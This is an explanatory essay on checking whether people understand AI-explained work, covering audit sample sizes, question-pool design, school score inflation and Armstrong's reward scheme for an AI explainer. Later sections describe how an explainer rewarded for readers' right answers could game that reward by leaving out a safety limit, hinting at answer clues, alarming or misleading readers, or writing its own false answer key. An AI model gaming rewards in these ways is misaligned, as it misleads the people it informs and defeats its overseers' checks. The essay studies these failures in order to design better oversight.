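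After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, or one that affects a critical system, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want no disciplinary action against individuals, partly so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

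### How many audits are enough?

If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to calculate how many audits a company needs. The last column extends their calculation to audits that catch only 60% of real gaps.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% | For 99% if audits catch 60% of gaps |
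|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 29 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget, but that figure assumes that an audit always exposes a gap when there is one. A 90-minute conversation about hundreds of code changes will miss some gaps, and if it misses 40% of them, the company needs 29 audits.

Nobody knows the real detection rate, because no company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, in which two auditors grade each team separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. High agreement wouldn't settle this either, since two auditors can miss the same gap. A company could learn more by including some people who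 had never worked on the contribution, without telling the auditors, and checking whether the auditors fail them.

Audits can also fail teams that do understand their work. If this happened 5% of the time, a company with no real gaps would still have a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. Perfect audits would have the same chance of finding a failure at a company where 5% of contributions have real gaps. One failure is a good reason to look more closely, as Bodkin and colleagues intend, but it is weak evidence of a company-wide problem.

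The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. This does no harm if the auditors draw each contribution at random from the whole company, because every draw then has the same chance of finding a failure, even if all the failures are in a few teams. But auditors need time to learn how a team works, so they may prefer to audit several contributions from the same team. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand none of their contributions and the rest understand all of theirs. If the auditors spread 17 audits among four randomly chosen teams, they have only about a 68% chance of finding a failure, instead of 99%.

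A 99% chance of finding at least one failure certifies little of the work. Suppose a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 would fail. Seventeen perfect audits would find about four of those 250 on average, leaving about 246 in use. If all 17 contributions passed, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail, or about 27% if audits catch 60% of gaps. It would have no direct evidence about the 983 contributions that nobody audited.

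The audits may improve some of those other contributions by giving people a reason to keep up with their work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. They expect the possibility of an audit to have a similar effect, but treat it as a secondary benefit.

### Choosing some audits by risk

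Random selection takes a lot of auditors' time when failures are rare. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed for a failure rate of 5% would take more than 4,000 hours. They therefore want auditors to pick some contributions based on signs that nobody understood them, such as records showing that people spent little time inspecting what their AI agents produced.

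Suppose 5% of all contributions would fail an audit, but auditors can identify a suspicious group in which 25% would. Seventeen random audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, and 17 audits of the suspicious group have a 99% chance. Nine random audits plus eight of the suspicious group have about a 94% chance.

The benefit depends on how good the warning signs are, and nobody has yet compared them with the results of audits. One possible warning sign is how much reviewers comment on code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in public AI projects, comments per thousand lines on changes with signs of AI use had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the general level in early 2024, compared with 46% for changes with no detected AI use. A drop in comments may show that reviewers everywhere are paying less attention, but it would do little to single out the work that AI wrote.

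Some audits still have to be random, because failures among suspicious contributions can't show how common failures are across the company. Auditors may skip the meeting about a contribution they chose themselves if the records suggest that people understood it, but they must hold one for every contribution chosen at random. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to report the two sets of results separately, because a rise in failures among suspicious contributions might mean only that auditors had become better at spotting them.

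## When do randomly drawn questions miss what matters?

Only 20 of Ana's 2,000 questions, or 1%, are about the safety limit, although a mistake about the limit could do patients more harm than a mistake about anything else in the change. Five random questions include at least one of the 20 about 5% of the time, and ten include one about 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of asking Ana about the limit, the hospital would need to draw 299 questions, which would take her five hours. (If the computer never repeats a question, 277 are enough.)

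Suppose a reviewer knows the rest of the change as well as the well-informed reader does, but thinks the limit applies to a whole day's doses when it applies to each order separately. Even if she gets all 20 questions about the limit wrong as a result, her domain score barely changes. On the 33-question test with a pass mark of 28, she passes 94% of the time, compared with 97% for the well-informed reader. Her pass is correct by the hospital's definition, because her domain score is above 80%, but she can still approve a change whose main danger she has misunderstood.

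### Making sure the important questions come up

The hospital could reserve one question for the limit. The computer would draw that question from the 20 and the others from the rest of the pool. The hospital would have to score the reserved question separately, because a reviewer who got only that question wrong would still meet a pass mark of nine out of ten.

One question about the limit is also an unreliable check, because someone who knows nothing about it guesses right a quarter of the time and a good reader occasionally slips. Asking five questions and allowing one mistake reduces both errors. A blind guesser then passes less than 2% of the time, and a reader who would get 95% of such questions right fails about 2% of the time. But if the change had six critical points, the hospital would need 30 questions for those points alone, and a reader who would get 95% of the questions on each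 point right would have a 13% chance of failing at least one point.

Another remedy is to draw a fixed number of questions from each topic, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. Suppose each of the ten topics has 200 questions. Ten questions drawn from the whole pool will miss three or four topics on average, whereas drawing one question per topic covers all ten. This matters because a reader who knows nine topics perfectly and nothing about the tenth has the same domain score, 92.5%, as one who knows 90% of every topic. If the ten questions are drawn from the whole pool, there is a 35% chance that none of them is on the topic the first reader doesn't know.

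Stratifying by topic hardly changes the chance of asking about the safety limit, though. If all 20 questions about the limit belong to a topic with 200 questions, the one drawn from that topic will concern the limit only one time in ten. To do better, the hospital would have to make the limit its own topic, which amounts to reserving a question for it.

The third option is to make the important questions more likely to be drawn. If one draw in five concerned the limit, 14 questions would be enough for a 95% chance of asking about it.

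| How the hospital draws ten questions | Chance of at least one on the limit | Average number on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 10% | 9.9 |
| One from each topic | 10% | 9.9 |
| One draw in five about the limit | 89% | 8 |
| One reserved for the limit | 100% | 9 |

Weighting also changes the domain score, because the limit now makes up a fifth of it. A reader who gets every question about the limit wrong and everything else right would score exactly 80%, still enough for a certificate. A serious gap lowers the score more under weighting, but only a separate rule can stop a reader from making up for it elsewhere.

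Professional testers usually make these choices in advance, in a *table of specifications* that lists what a test must cover and in what proportions. The textbook chapter *Content validity* outlines a 150-question test of early literacy. The test covers eight skills in three areas, with 30 questions (20%) on picture naming but only ten (7%) on sound blending. Ana's hospital could list its ten topics down the side of such a table and three kinds of question across the top: recalling what the program does, predicting what it will do in a new case, and spotting a fault in the code. Asking one question for each combination would take 30 questions.

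A table makes some gaps easy to see, because an empty cell is easier to notice than a missing question in a list of 2,000. *Unified validity and threats*, a later chapter of the same textbook, recommends using the outline to look for parts of a subject that the test leaves out. But somebody has to choose the rows and decide which matter most. Fitzpatrick's *The Meaning of Content Validity* describes how testers usually do this. For school tests, they ask teachers and subject experts to agree on what is important. For employment tests, they study the job or ask people who know it well. The hospital could ask pharmacists and nurses which dosing mistakes do the most damage. They would probably put the limit near the top, even if they had never seen the code.

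### Is there a population of questions to sample from?

All these methods start from a list of questions that somebody wrote. Testers have long described such lists as samples from something larger. According to Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, Lennon's 1956 definition of content validity treated a person's answers as a sample of her responses to a "real or hypothetical universe of situations". Loevinger objected in 1965 that nobody can sample from questions that don't exist yet. A population must have either members that someone could list, at least in principle, or a rule that generates them.

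In generalizability theory, Cronbach and his colleagues let the person making the decision define the universe of observations. According to *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), this person should ask which other observations would have served the purpose equally well. The *universe score* is the average over all of these observations. On this view, the tester states and defends a choice of universe, and different testers can reasonably choose different ones.

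That freedom has a drawback, because a narrow universe makes a test look more dependable. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. The two interviewers often got different impressions of the same survivor. With one interviewer and one rater, the coefficient that corresponds to reliability was 0.33. If the researchers had wanted to know only what that particular interviewer would find, the same figures would give a coefficient of about 0.66. Similarly, a hospital can get very consistent results by deciding that only four-option questions count, but it will then learn only how people do on four-option questions.

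Michael Kane distinguished between the set of questions a test samples and the wider range of performance people care about. Statistics can support an inference from Ana's ten answers to how she would do on all 2,000 questions. Inferring how well she would review code requires separate evidence, such as data on whether people with high scores find more faults in real code.

McDonald answers Loevinger by asking what the questions have in common. A domain exists if the tester can say what would make a further question belong to it. Vocabulary and arithmetic meet this criterion easily, because a tester can keep writing new questions almost endlessly. A test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies doesn't, because it runs out after nine questions. A test on the keys of Haydn's 104 symphonies falls somewhere in between.

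But McDonald doesn't think writing questions is like picking people at random from a population. He suspects that writers usually produce the best questions first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the subject and start to form their own groups. If he is right, the proportions in a large pool partly reflect how easy each topic was to write about. Ana's pool may contain only 20 questions about the limit because a writer ran out of ideas, while a table of standard doses could supply hundreds. The "1%" would then have nothing to do with how much the limit matters, and the hospital would have no reason to keep that percentage.

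McDonald also shows that two writers could extend the same set of questions in different directions. One might add questions about feeling anxious alone to an anxiety questionnaire, while the other might add questions about feeling anxious in a crowd. The first set would partly measure how much people like company, and the second how much they dislike it. Similarly, one writer could extend ten questions about the dosing change with questions about code, and another with questions about the ward. A programmer might pass one of the resulting pools and fail the other.

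### A fair draw from a narrow pool

Loevinger's objection doesn't apply directly to Ana's hospital, because the hospital has an actual list of questions. Drawing from it at random prevents anyone from picking easy or hard questions on purpose, but doesn't help if the list leaves something out.

Suppose a share u of everything Ana should understand is missing from the pool, and she would get a share p of the pool right. The share of the whole domain that she could answer then lies somewhere between these two limits:

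(1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u

If a fifth of the domain is missing and her score on the pool is 92.5%, her score on the whole domain could be anywhere from 74% to 94%. Neither asking her all 2,000 questions nor knowing p exactly would narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the missing fifth. The hospital can't calculate the range without some idea of u.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick calls this problem *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that the test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. Fitzpatrick gives the example of an algebra test that covers linear algebra and logarithms but not trigonometry. Its scores are a poor basis for conclusions about algebra as a whole, however carefully the tester chose the questions on the other two topics.

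Messick pairs this with the opposite fault, *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which scores also depend on something the tester didn't mean to measure. Long, complicated sentences can make a question hard for a reviewer who understands the program but reads English slowly. Someone who doesn't understand the program may find a question easy because its wording contains clues. Messick says both faults affect every test to some degree. In Ana's case, a random draw would carry both faults from the pool into each short test in roughly the same proportions.

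Testers usually look for these faults by asking experts whether each question belongs to the subject and whether the questions together represent it. Fitzpatrick argues that such judgements describe the test but don't establish what its scores mean. Kane warns that the judgements tend to be subjective and to confirm what the testers already believed. Messick recommends studying how people reach their answers, for example by asking them to think aloud. When physics teachers did something similar, they changed their view of what their examinations had been measuring.

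### Students who could solve the standard problems

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of whether students understand force as Newton did. Each question offers the Newtonian answer alongside common-sense alternatives, such as the idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. The questions require no calculation, and most professors at first thought them too trivial to be informative. They were then surprised by how poorly their own students scored.

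More than 2,000 students took the test. In regular high-school classes in Arizona, the average rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. In a conventional university course at Arizona State, it rose from 52% to 63%. Students at the end of a regular Harvard course averaged 77%. Hestenes and colleagues treat 80% as the threshold for Newtonian thinking. They note that students with moderate scores can do well on conventional tests and get good grades in physics.

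Two questions tested whether students knew that heavy objects fall no faster than light ones (ignoring air resistance), but students did much better on the one that resembled what most classes discuss. On another question, about how forces combine, students could reach the right answer by wrongly assuming that the stronger force alone determines the motion. Interviews with 20 high-school students showed that right answers for the wrong reasons were fairly common, while students who understood an idea rarely got a question about it wrong. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat all but the highest scores as an upper limit on what a student understands.

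In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) describes giving an earlier version of this test to a physics class at Harvard. One student asked whether to answer "according to what you taught us, or by the way I think". Ana could have the same doubt about a question drawn from the explanation. If she repeats what she read, the hospital learns little about what she expects the program to do.

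Mazur then compared conceptual and conventional problems directly. In the conceptual problem on a 1991 midterm, students had to say what would happen in a simple electric circuit when someone closed a switch. The conventional problem covered the same principles, but students had to set up and solve two equations. About 52% of the students had scores on the two problems that were within three points of each other, out of ten. Another 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual problem, and 9% did worse on the conventional one. Some students scored ten on the conventional problem and zero on the conceptual one.

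Scores on two single problems often differ by chance, as the low reliability of single tasks suggests, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the problems measured different things. But chance can't easily explain why over 40% of the students made the same mistake, thinking that closing the switch wouldn't change the current through the battery. Mazur saw the same imbalance in many other pairs of problems that semester.

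Experienced people have this difficulty too. Lillian McDermott, who studied how people learn physics, reports that only about 15% of high-school physics teachers and university scientists from other fields correctly answered a question about bulbs in circuits. About 70% of teaching assistants and postdoctoral researchers in physics did. People who thought that a circuit uses up current could often state the rule that current is conserved. Likewise, Ana might correctly say that the limit applies to each order and still not realise that two orders can add up to twice the limit.

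The mix of questions in Ana's pool therefore matters a lot. Suppose 1,800 of them ask about what the explanation says, and 200 ask what the program would do in a new situation. A reader who gets 95% of the first kind right and 35% of the second has a domain score of 89% and deserves a certificate under the hospital's rule. If the writers had produced 1,000 of each kind, the same reader would have a domain score of 65%, well below the cut score.

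A hospital that can ask only a few questions should probably favour the second kind. In Mazur's class, far more students managed the equations without the concept than the other way round. After Mazur began to teach mainly concepts in lectures, his students also did better on conventional problems. The 1991 class took the 1985 final examination and scored higher on average than the 1985 class had. These were different students, so part of the improvement may have had another cause, but the change clearly didn't ruin their ability to calculate.

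### Who writes questions about what the explainer left out?

Hestenes interviewed 16 graduate students in physics and found that only two properly understood buoyancy, the upward push that makes things float. He and his colleagues blame this mostly on physics courses giving the subject little attention. People tend not to know what their teachers skipped. If the same teachers write the test, they are likely to skip it there too, so the question pool will have the fewest questions on the topics students understand least.

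This problem is severe at Ana's hospital because the explainer may know more about the change than anyone on the staff. Suppose the new program uses an average adult's weight whenever a patient's weight is missing from the record. The explanation doesn't mention this rule, perhaps because the explainer considered it minor, but it could give a small child a dose several times too high. If people write the questions from the explanation, none will cover a child with no recorded weight.

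The same thing happens if the explainer writes the questions from its own explanation. A different AI system, working from the code without seeing the explanation, would have a better chance of finding the omission. But if it resembles the explainer or learned from similar material, it may consider the same details minor. The hospital would get more independent questions by using several sources:

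- **The code.** A programmer can list every condition that the changed code checks and require at least one question about each. This would reveal the rule about missing weights, but not a check that the code ought to make and doesn't.
- **Past accidents.** Records of earlier dosing errors show what has gone wrong in practice, whether or not the explainer thought it relevant.
- **The staff.** Nurses and pharmacists can write down what they would want to know about any new dosing program before they read the explanation, so that the explanation doesn't decide what they think about.

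The hospital also needs correct answers to these questions, and those are difficult to get if the explainer is the only expert. With software, someone can run the program in a test environment to find out what it does with two simultaneous orders or a missing weight. Answers about why a drug works or whether an economic policy will succeed may be much harder to get without trusting the explainer.

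The hospital can make only a rough estimate of how many questions nobody has thought of. To do so, it can borrow a technique that ecologists use to count wild animals. Two teams separately list the critical points in the change. If the first team finds *a* points, the second finds *b*, and *c* points are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b*/*c*. Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 points, with eight in common. Together they have found 14 of an estimated 15, so they have probably missed about one. If they have only four in common, they have found 18 of an estimated 30, and the pool may have no questions about the other 12.

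The estimate assumes that the two teams find points independently. But some points are more obvious than others, so both teams will tend to find the same ones and the estimate will be too low. It will be lower still if both teams learned about the change from the explainer. Their lists might then agree almost perfectly, no matter how much the explanation left out.

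## What changes when the explainer is rewarded for right answers?

So far the hospital has used the answers to judge Ana or the explanation. The company that trains the explainer could also use them to reward the AI whenever a reader answers correctly. One random question per reader is then enough, because bad luck that would make a single certificate unreliable averages out over thousands of rewards. But this also rewards the AI for anything else that raises scores, including methods that don't improve readers' understanding.

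### Armstrong's exam

*True understanding comes from passing exams* describes a scheme of this kind with two AIs. One is the explainer, and the other, which we can call the translator, only puts questions into plain words.

1. The designers assemble a vast set of yes-or-no questions. On the evidence both AIs start with, each question is about as likely to have the answer yes as no. For every question, the set also contains its opposite.
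2. The explainer receives extra evidence, works out what follows from it, and tries to get a person to understand the result.
3. Occasionally, and without warning, there is an exam. A computer draws one question from the set.
4. The translator, which has seen neither the extra evidence nor the person, words the question so that a person can follow it.
5. The person answers yes or no. Both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

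Armstrong compares the translator to an invigilator who clarifies the questions on an exam sheet. The scheme needs one because the original questions may be formal statements about proteins that no layperson could read. Each of the other rules blocks a particular way to cheat or saves time:

| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The set is too large to memorise | The explainer teaches a list of answers |
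| The explainer doesn't know the question in advance and can't advise once the computer has drawn it | It tells the person that one answer |
| The translator doesn't know the answer | It hides the answer in the wording |
| The translator has no contact with the person | It draws out what the explainer said, works out the answer and passes it on |
| Every question comes with its opposite | If most answers were no, the explainer could tell the person always to say no |
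| The starting evidence doesn't favour either answer | The translator works out the likely answer and hints at it |
| The exam is occasional and a surprise | People face an exam after every explanation, or the explainer makes an effort only when it expects one |

Because the odds are even, someone who knows only what the AIs knew at the start would get about half the questions right. A higher average suggests that the explanation taught people something, but experienced readers like Ana may start above half, so the hospital would still need a comparison group that hadn't read it.

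### Why one question is enough for a reward

If the explainer earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it earns p points on average from a reader whose domain score is p. A single answer is therefore an unbiased measure of p, though a very noisy one. To earn as many points as possible in the long run, the explainer has to raise its readers' domain scores as far as possible.

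If n readers with domain scores p₁ to pₙ each answer one question independently, the standard error of their average result is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

Each term p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the standard error is at most 1/(2√n). With 10,000 explained cases, that limit is 0.005, or half a percentage point.

Suppose the company wants to choose between two explainers whose readers answer 70% and 72% of questions correctly on average. If each explainer has one reader who answers one question, the better explainer scores higher 22% of the time, the worse one scores higher 20% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With 10,000 readers each, the two-point difference is about three times its standard error, so the company will almost certainly choose correctly. It still couldn't certify any of the 20,000 readers, because each has answered only one question.

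Surprise exams make the data slower to collect. If one explanation in a hundred leads to an exam, 10,000 answers take a million explanations. A single hospital would never reach that many for one change, but a company whose explainer describes changes to many programs might. Making exams rare doesn't change which explanation is best for the explainer, because it reduces the expected reward for every explanation in the same proportion.

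The reward depends on how many questions the pool has on each topic, which can make an existing gap worse. Suppose five minutes on the safety limit would raise Ana's chance of correctly answering the 20 questions about it from 25% to 95%, adding 0.7 points to her domain score. Suppose five minutes on standard doses would instead raise her chance on 200 other questions from 70% to 80%, adding a full point. An explainer that has to be brief would then get a higher reward by leaving out the limit, even though the limit matters most to patients.

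### Objections to the scheme

Armstrong suggested that making the two AIs less certain about each other might stop people from passing with a memorised code instead of understanding.

A commenter doubted that suitable sets of questions exist. The questions would have to be formal enough for a machine to produce in huge numbers, incomprehensible to people in that form, yet translatable into plain words. The commenter could think only of hopeless examples, such as whether the 2,356th number describing some physical system would exceed 21.783 after a certain time. Armstrong didn't answer this comment, but the original post concedes that questions are rarely both precise enough for the AI and clear to a person, and that when they are, people might do better to ask the AI them directly.

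Software is an easier case. The hospital could combine 20 drugs, 100 body weights, 50 doses and ten levels of kidney function into a million possible orders, then run the program to see which ones it blocks. The question "Will the program issue this order?" is precise, and Ana can read it without a translator. The hospital could pair each question with its opposite and use mainly orders near the boundary between issued and blocked, where the answer isn't obvious. But these questions only cover what the program does, and a reviewer also has to judge whether it should behave that way.

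The same commenter pointed out that the scheme seems to assume some other protection against an AI that changes the person's mind in a terrible way. Armstrong didn't answer this either. The rules keep the translator away from the person, but the explainer can talk to her freely, and it earns the same reward no matter how she comes to answer correctly. It could alarm her into studying for hours, or leave her with false beliefs about things the questions don't cover. Armstrong also asks in his post whether an AI should account for human biases by giving people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. The exam would reward this, because it tests only the impression.

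### Teachers judged by their pupils' scores

American schools have decades of experience with rewards for right answers. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, who helped develop standardised tests, warned that a widely used test tends to become the real aim of teaching. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and reviews the evidence that it came true. None of the studies he reviews tested Armstrong's scheme, and teachers have motives besides scores, but the studies show which weaknesses people found in real tests.

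In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor city district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. It reported scores in years and months of schooling, so a score of 3.7 is the level of a typical third-grader in the seventh month of the year. The typical school's mathematics score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the district switched tests, and by 1990 it had recovered to 4.3.

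To find out whether the pupils had really caught up, the researchers gave the old test again in 1990, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The typical school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. They also compared how individual pupils did on the district's test and on others:

| Other test taken in 1990 | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the district's test | 1 month lower | 1 month lower |
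| The district's old test, with updated norms | 7 months lower | No difference |
| A new test of the same content with other types of question | 7 months lower | 3 months lower |

Because the other types of question might simply be harder, the researchers first calibrated the new test in two other districts.

The first row of the table matters most for random questions. Pupils did almost as well on another version of the district's test, so they can't simply have memorised the questions, but their scores still overstated how much mathematics they knew. Using another version of a test is much like drawing new random questions from the same pool, and in this district it didn't reveal that the scores were too high.

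*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, calls the evidence less than abundant and objects that the 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues doesn't name the district or the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared political damage. The anonymity makes their result hard to check, but later studies of named places found similar gaps.

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the state used the scores in judging teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the results with those from NAEP, in which Texas schools had no stake. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of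 colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. The schools' averages on these tests correlated at 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but at only −0.07 to 0.21 with their averages on the state test. The schools weren't a representative sample, and the researchers didn't establish why the state test results differed from the others, though they thought narrow test preparation was a plausible reason. Some of the learning was real, since Texas fourth-graders also improved more than the national average on NAEP mathematics. Another team at RAND, Klein's research organisation, had praised the state's NAEP gains, according to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*.

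From 1996–97, Chicago required pupils in three grades to reach a minimum test score to move up. The city also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, estimates that the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading, compared with other Midwestern cities. Scores on a low-stakes state exam showed no comparable jump.

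The mathematics gains were largest on computation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasised, and small or absent on estimation, data interpretation and multi-step problems. In reading, pupils improved most on the questions at the end of the exam, which suggests that they were trying harder for longer. Teacher cheating had increased, but Jacob reports that it could explain only an extremely small part of the gains.

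Chicago's schools also responded to the details of the rules. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than those above or below them, which fits a rule that rewards schools for getting pupils over a threshold. An explainer rewarded for each certificate would likewise have little reason to help a reader at 40% reach 50%, since she would still fail. A reward for each right answer avoids this. The schools also placed more pupils in special education or otherwise left them out of testing. An explainer could raise its average in a similar way by making weak readers give up before the exam, unless the company counted each dropout as a wrong answer.

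### Would a huge random pool have prevented this?

Texas used new questions every year, and Chicago never used the same version of its test two years running, but neither measure was enough because the new questions resembled the old ones. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examined how predictable the New York and Massachusetts mathematics tests were from 2006 to 2008. Over those three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58% of the state's curriculum standards, while the Massachusetts test covered 90%.

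The questions on each standard could be predictable too. Koretz describes a New York standard on using percentages, which had 12 test questions in five years. Eleven of them asked pupils either to find a percentage of a number or to find it and then add or subtract it. Another standard asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵. Four of its five questions showed four such numbers and asked for the largest. A pupil could get these right by picking the number with the largest exponent, without knowing what the exponent meant.

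Koretz distinguishes two ways to exploit such patterns. In *reallocation*, teachers spend more time on material the test usually covers and less on the rest. In *coaching*, they teach pupils to use incidental features of the questions. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, found signs of reallocation in three states, where pupils did better on standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years.

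Scores rose more than learning did because the tests covered their subjects thinly and predictably, and teachers knew this and could take advantage of it. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching the test to the curriculum isn't enough to prevent this. In 2009 the economist Eric Hanushek suggested that schools give each pupil random questions from a large bank. If the bank covered everything relevant, he thought, schools could even publish the questions and let teachers teach to the test.

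Drawing questions at random from a broad pool removes much of the gain from reallocating teaching time to tested topics. A New York teacher who could predict the test perfectly could have skipped 42% of the standards without losing any marks. If the questions had been drawn at random from a pool that covered all the standards equally, skipping the same standards would have put 42% of the marks at risk. Topics missing from the pool would still be safe to skip, and topics with few questions would be nearly as safe.

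Coaching is harder to prevent, because a large pool isn't necessarily a varied one. A computer could produce millions of questions by putting new numbers into New York's two forms of percentage question, but a pupil who had learned two routines could answer them all. A huge pool can also contain clues in the wording. Suppose the longest option is correct in 40% of Ana's four-option questions instead of 25%. If the explainer tells the partial reader to pick the longest option whenever she doesn't know, her domain score rises from 70% to 76%. The explainer would have to teach her 160 more answers to raise her score that much honestly.

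An AI might find such clues faster than teachers did, because a teacher sees perhaps a few dozen old questions a year, while an explainer in training could get feedback from many thousands of answers. If explanations that happened to contain useful clues earned more reward, training would make such clues more common, even if nobody intended it.

One advantage of a reward scheme over a school exam is that its questions can vary more. Koretz explains that test makers keep questions similar partly to make scores more comparable from year to year. Similar questions reduce random error but make the test easier to exploit, so the results become more precise and more misleading. A company that averages 10,000 answers can tolerate the extra random error, so it can mix four-option questions with written answers, faulty code and imaginary cases from the ward, and keep changing the mixture.

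The company should also check the results with questions that don't affect the reward, much as researchers used NAEP to check the state tests. Klein and colleagues recommend doing such audits periodically. Suppose the average on the rewarded questions has risen from 70% to 85%. If 400 readers each answer one audit question, the margin of error is under five points, which is small enough to show whether the audit score has also risen or is still near 70%. Different people should write the audit questions, in other formats. If the company starts to choose explainers by their audit scores, those questions become part of the reward and it will need new ones.

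### Who decides which answers are right?

In Armstrong's scheme, only the explainer has the answers. This suits the scheme's purpose, because Armstrong thinks getting the truth out of an AI is conceptually fairly easy and making that truth understandable is hard. But if the explainer is wrong, a person can pass the exam by accurately repeating a false explanation.

An explainer that supplied its own answer key could get more reward for a false explanation than a true one, because false explanations are sometimes simpler. Suppose 80% of readers answer questions about the safety limit correctly after reading a true account of how the program treats separate orders. A false account, which says the limit covers the whole day, is easier to remember, and 95% of its readers give answers that match it. The explainer's key would mark those answers correct.

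The answer key therefore has to come from somewhere else. The hospital can get the answers to Ana's questions by running the program. Readers of the false account would then get nearly every question about separate orders wrong, and that pattern would reveal the explainer's mistake. If 40 people guessed at random on a four-option question, about ten would be right, and the chance of two or fewer being right is about one in a thousand. Readers who do that much worse than guessing have probably learned something false.

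The hospital could also mark each answer twice, once against the explanation and once against the program. A reader whose answer matches neither has probably not followed the explanation. If the answer matches the explanation but not the program, the reader followed the explanation, but the explanation was wrong.

Readers don't reliably notice such mistakes themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model's answer was correct for three of each person's four questions.

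People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the discussion, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The odds they gave it typically increased about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. The chance of a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy made no detectable difference.

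Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This made them defer less to the model and do better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In the main experiment of the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, people checked a model's answers by researching them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not they had extra help with the research.

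Recchia and colleagues note that these results cover only simple methods and give little evidence about whether better forms of oversight could work. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The participants may have done so by relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model otherwise. As models improve, people know fewer things that the model doesn't, so this strategy turns into copying the model's answers.

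Ana would also pass the hospital's test by copying the explainer. If it is right about 90% of the 2,000 questions and she believes every answer, her domain score is 90%, well above the cut score, even though she can't catch any of its mistakes. Even with an independent answer key, the hospital won't see this unless it looks separately at the questions the explainer gets wrong. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, people's final answers were right on 72 of the 192 questions (38%) that the model had answered wrongly, and on about 82% of the others.

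The hospital could find these questions by having the explainer answer the whole pool and comparing its answers with what the program does. An explainer that is right 90% of the time would leave 200 such questions. One that is right 99.5% of the time would leave ten, and a question drawn at random would have only a 1 in 200 chance of being one of them.

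## Can one question that asks for an explanation replace many short ones?

A four-option question takes Ana about a minute and shows only whether she picked the right option. The hospital could instead ask her to explain in her own words how the program decides which orders to block. If she states the right rule, she has in a sense answered every question about which orders the program blocks.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham build a second version of their testing procedure on this idea. They use "explanation" to mean an exact method for working out answers, such as code, an equation or a specific lookup table. They don't count wording that is merely convincing, and give the example of a language model whose explanations are plausible but worthless.

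### How many questions a procedure replaces

Suppose a person states a procedure that covers a share w of the domain and earns an average score s there. The tester stops drawing questions from that part and draws only from the rest. If L is the lower limit on the person's average score for the rest, the lower limit for the whole domain is:

w × s + (1 − w) × L

Only the second term is uncertain, so the uncertainty about the whole domain is only 1 − w times the uncertainty about the rest.

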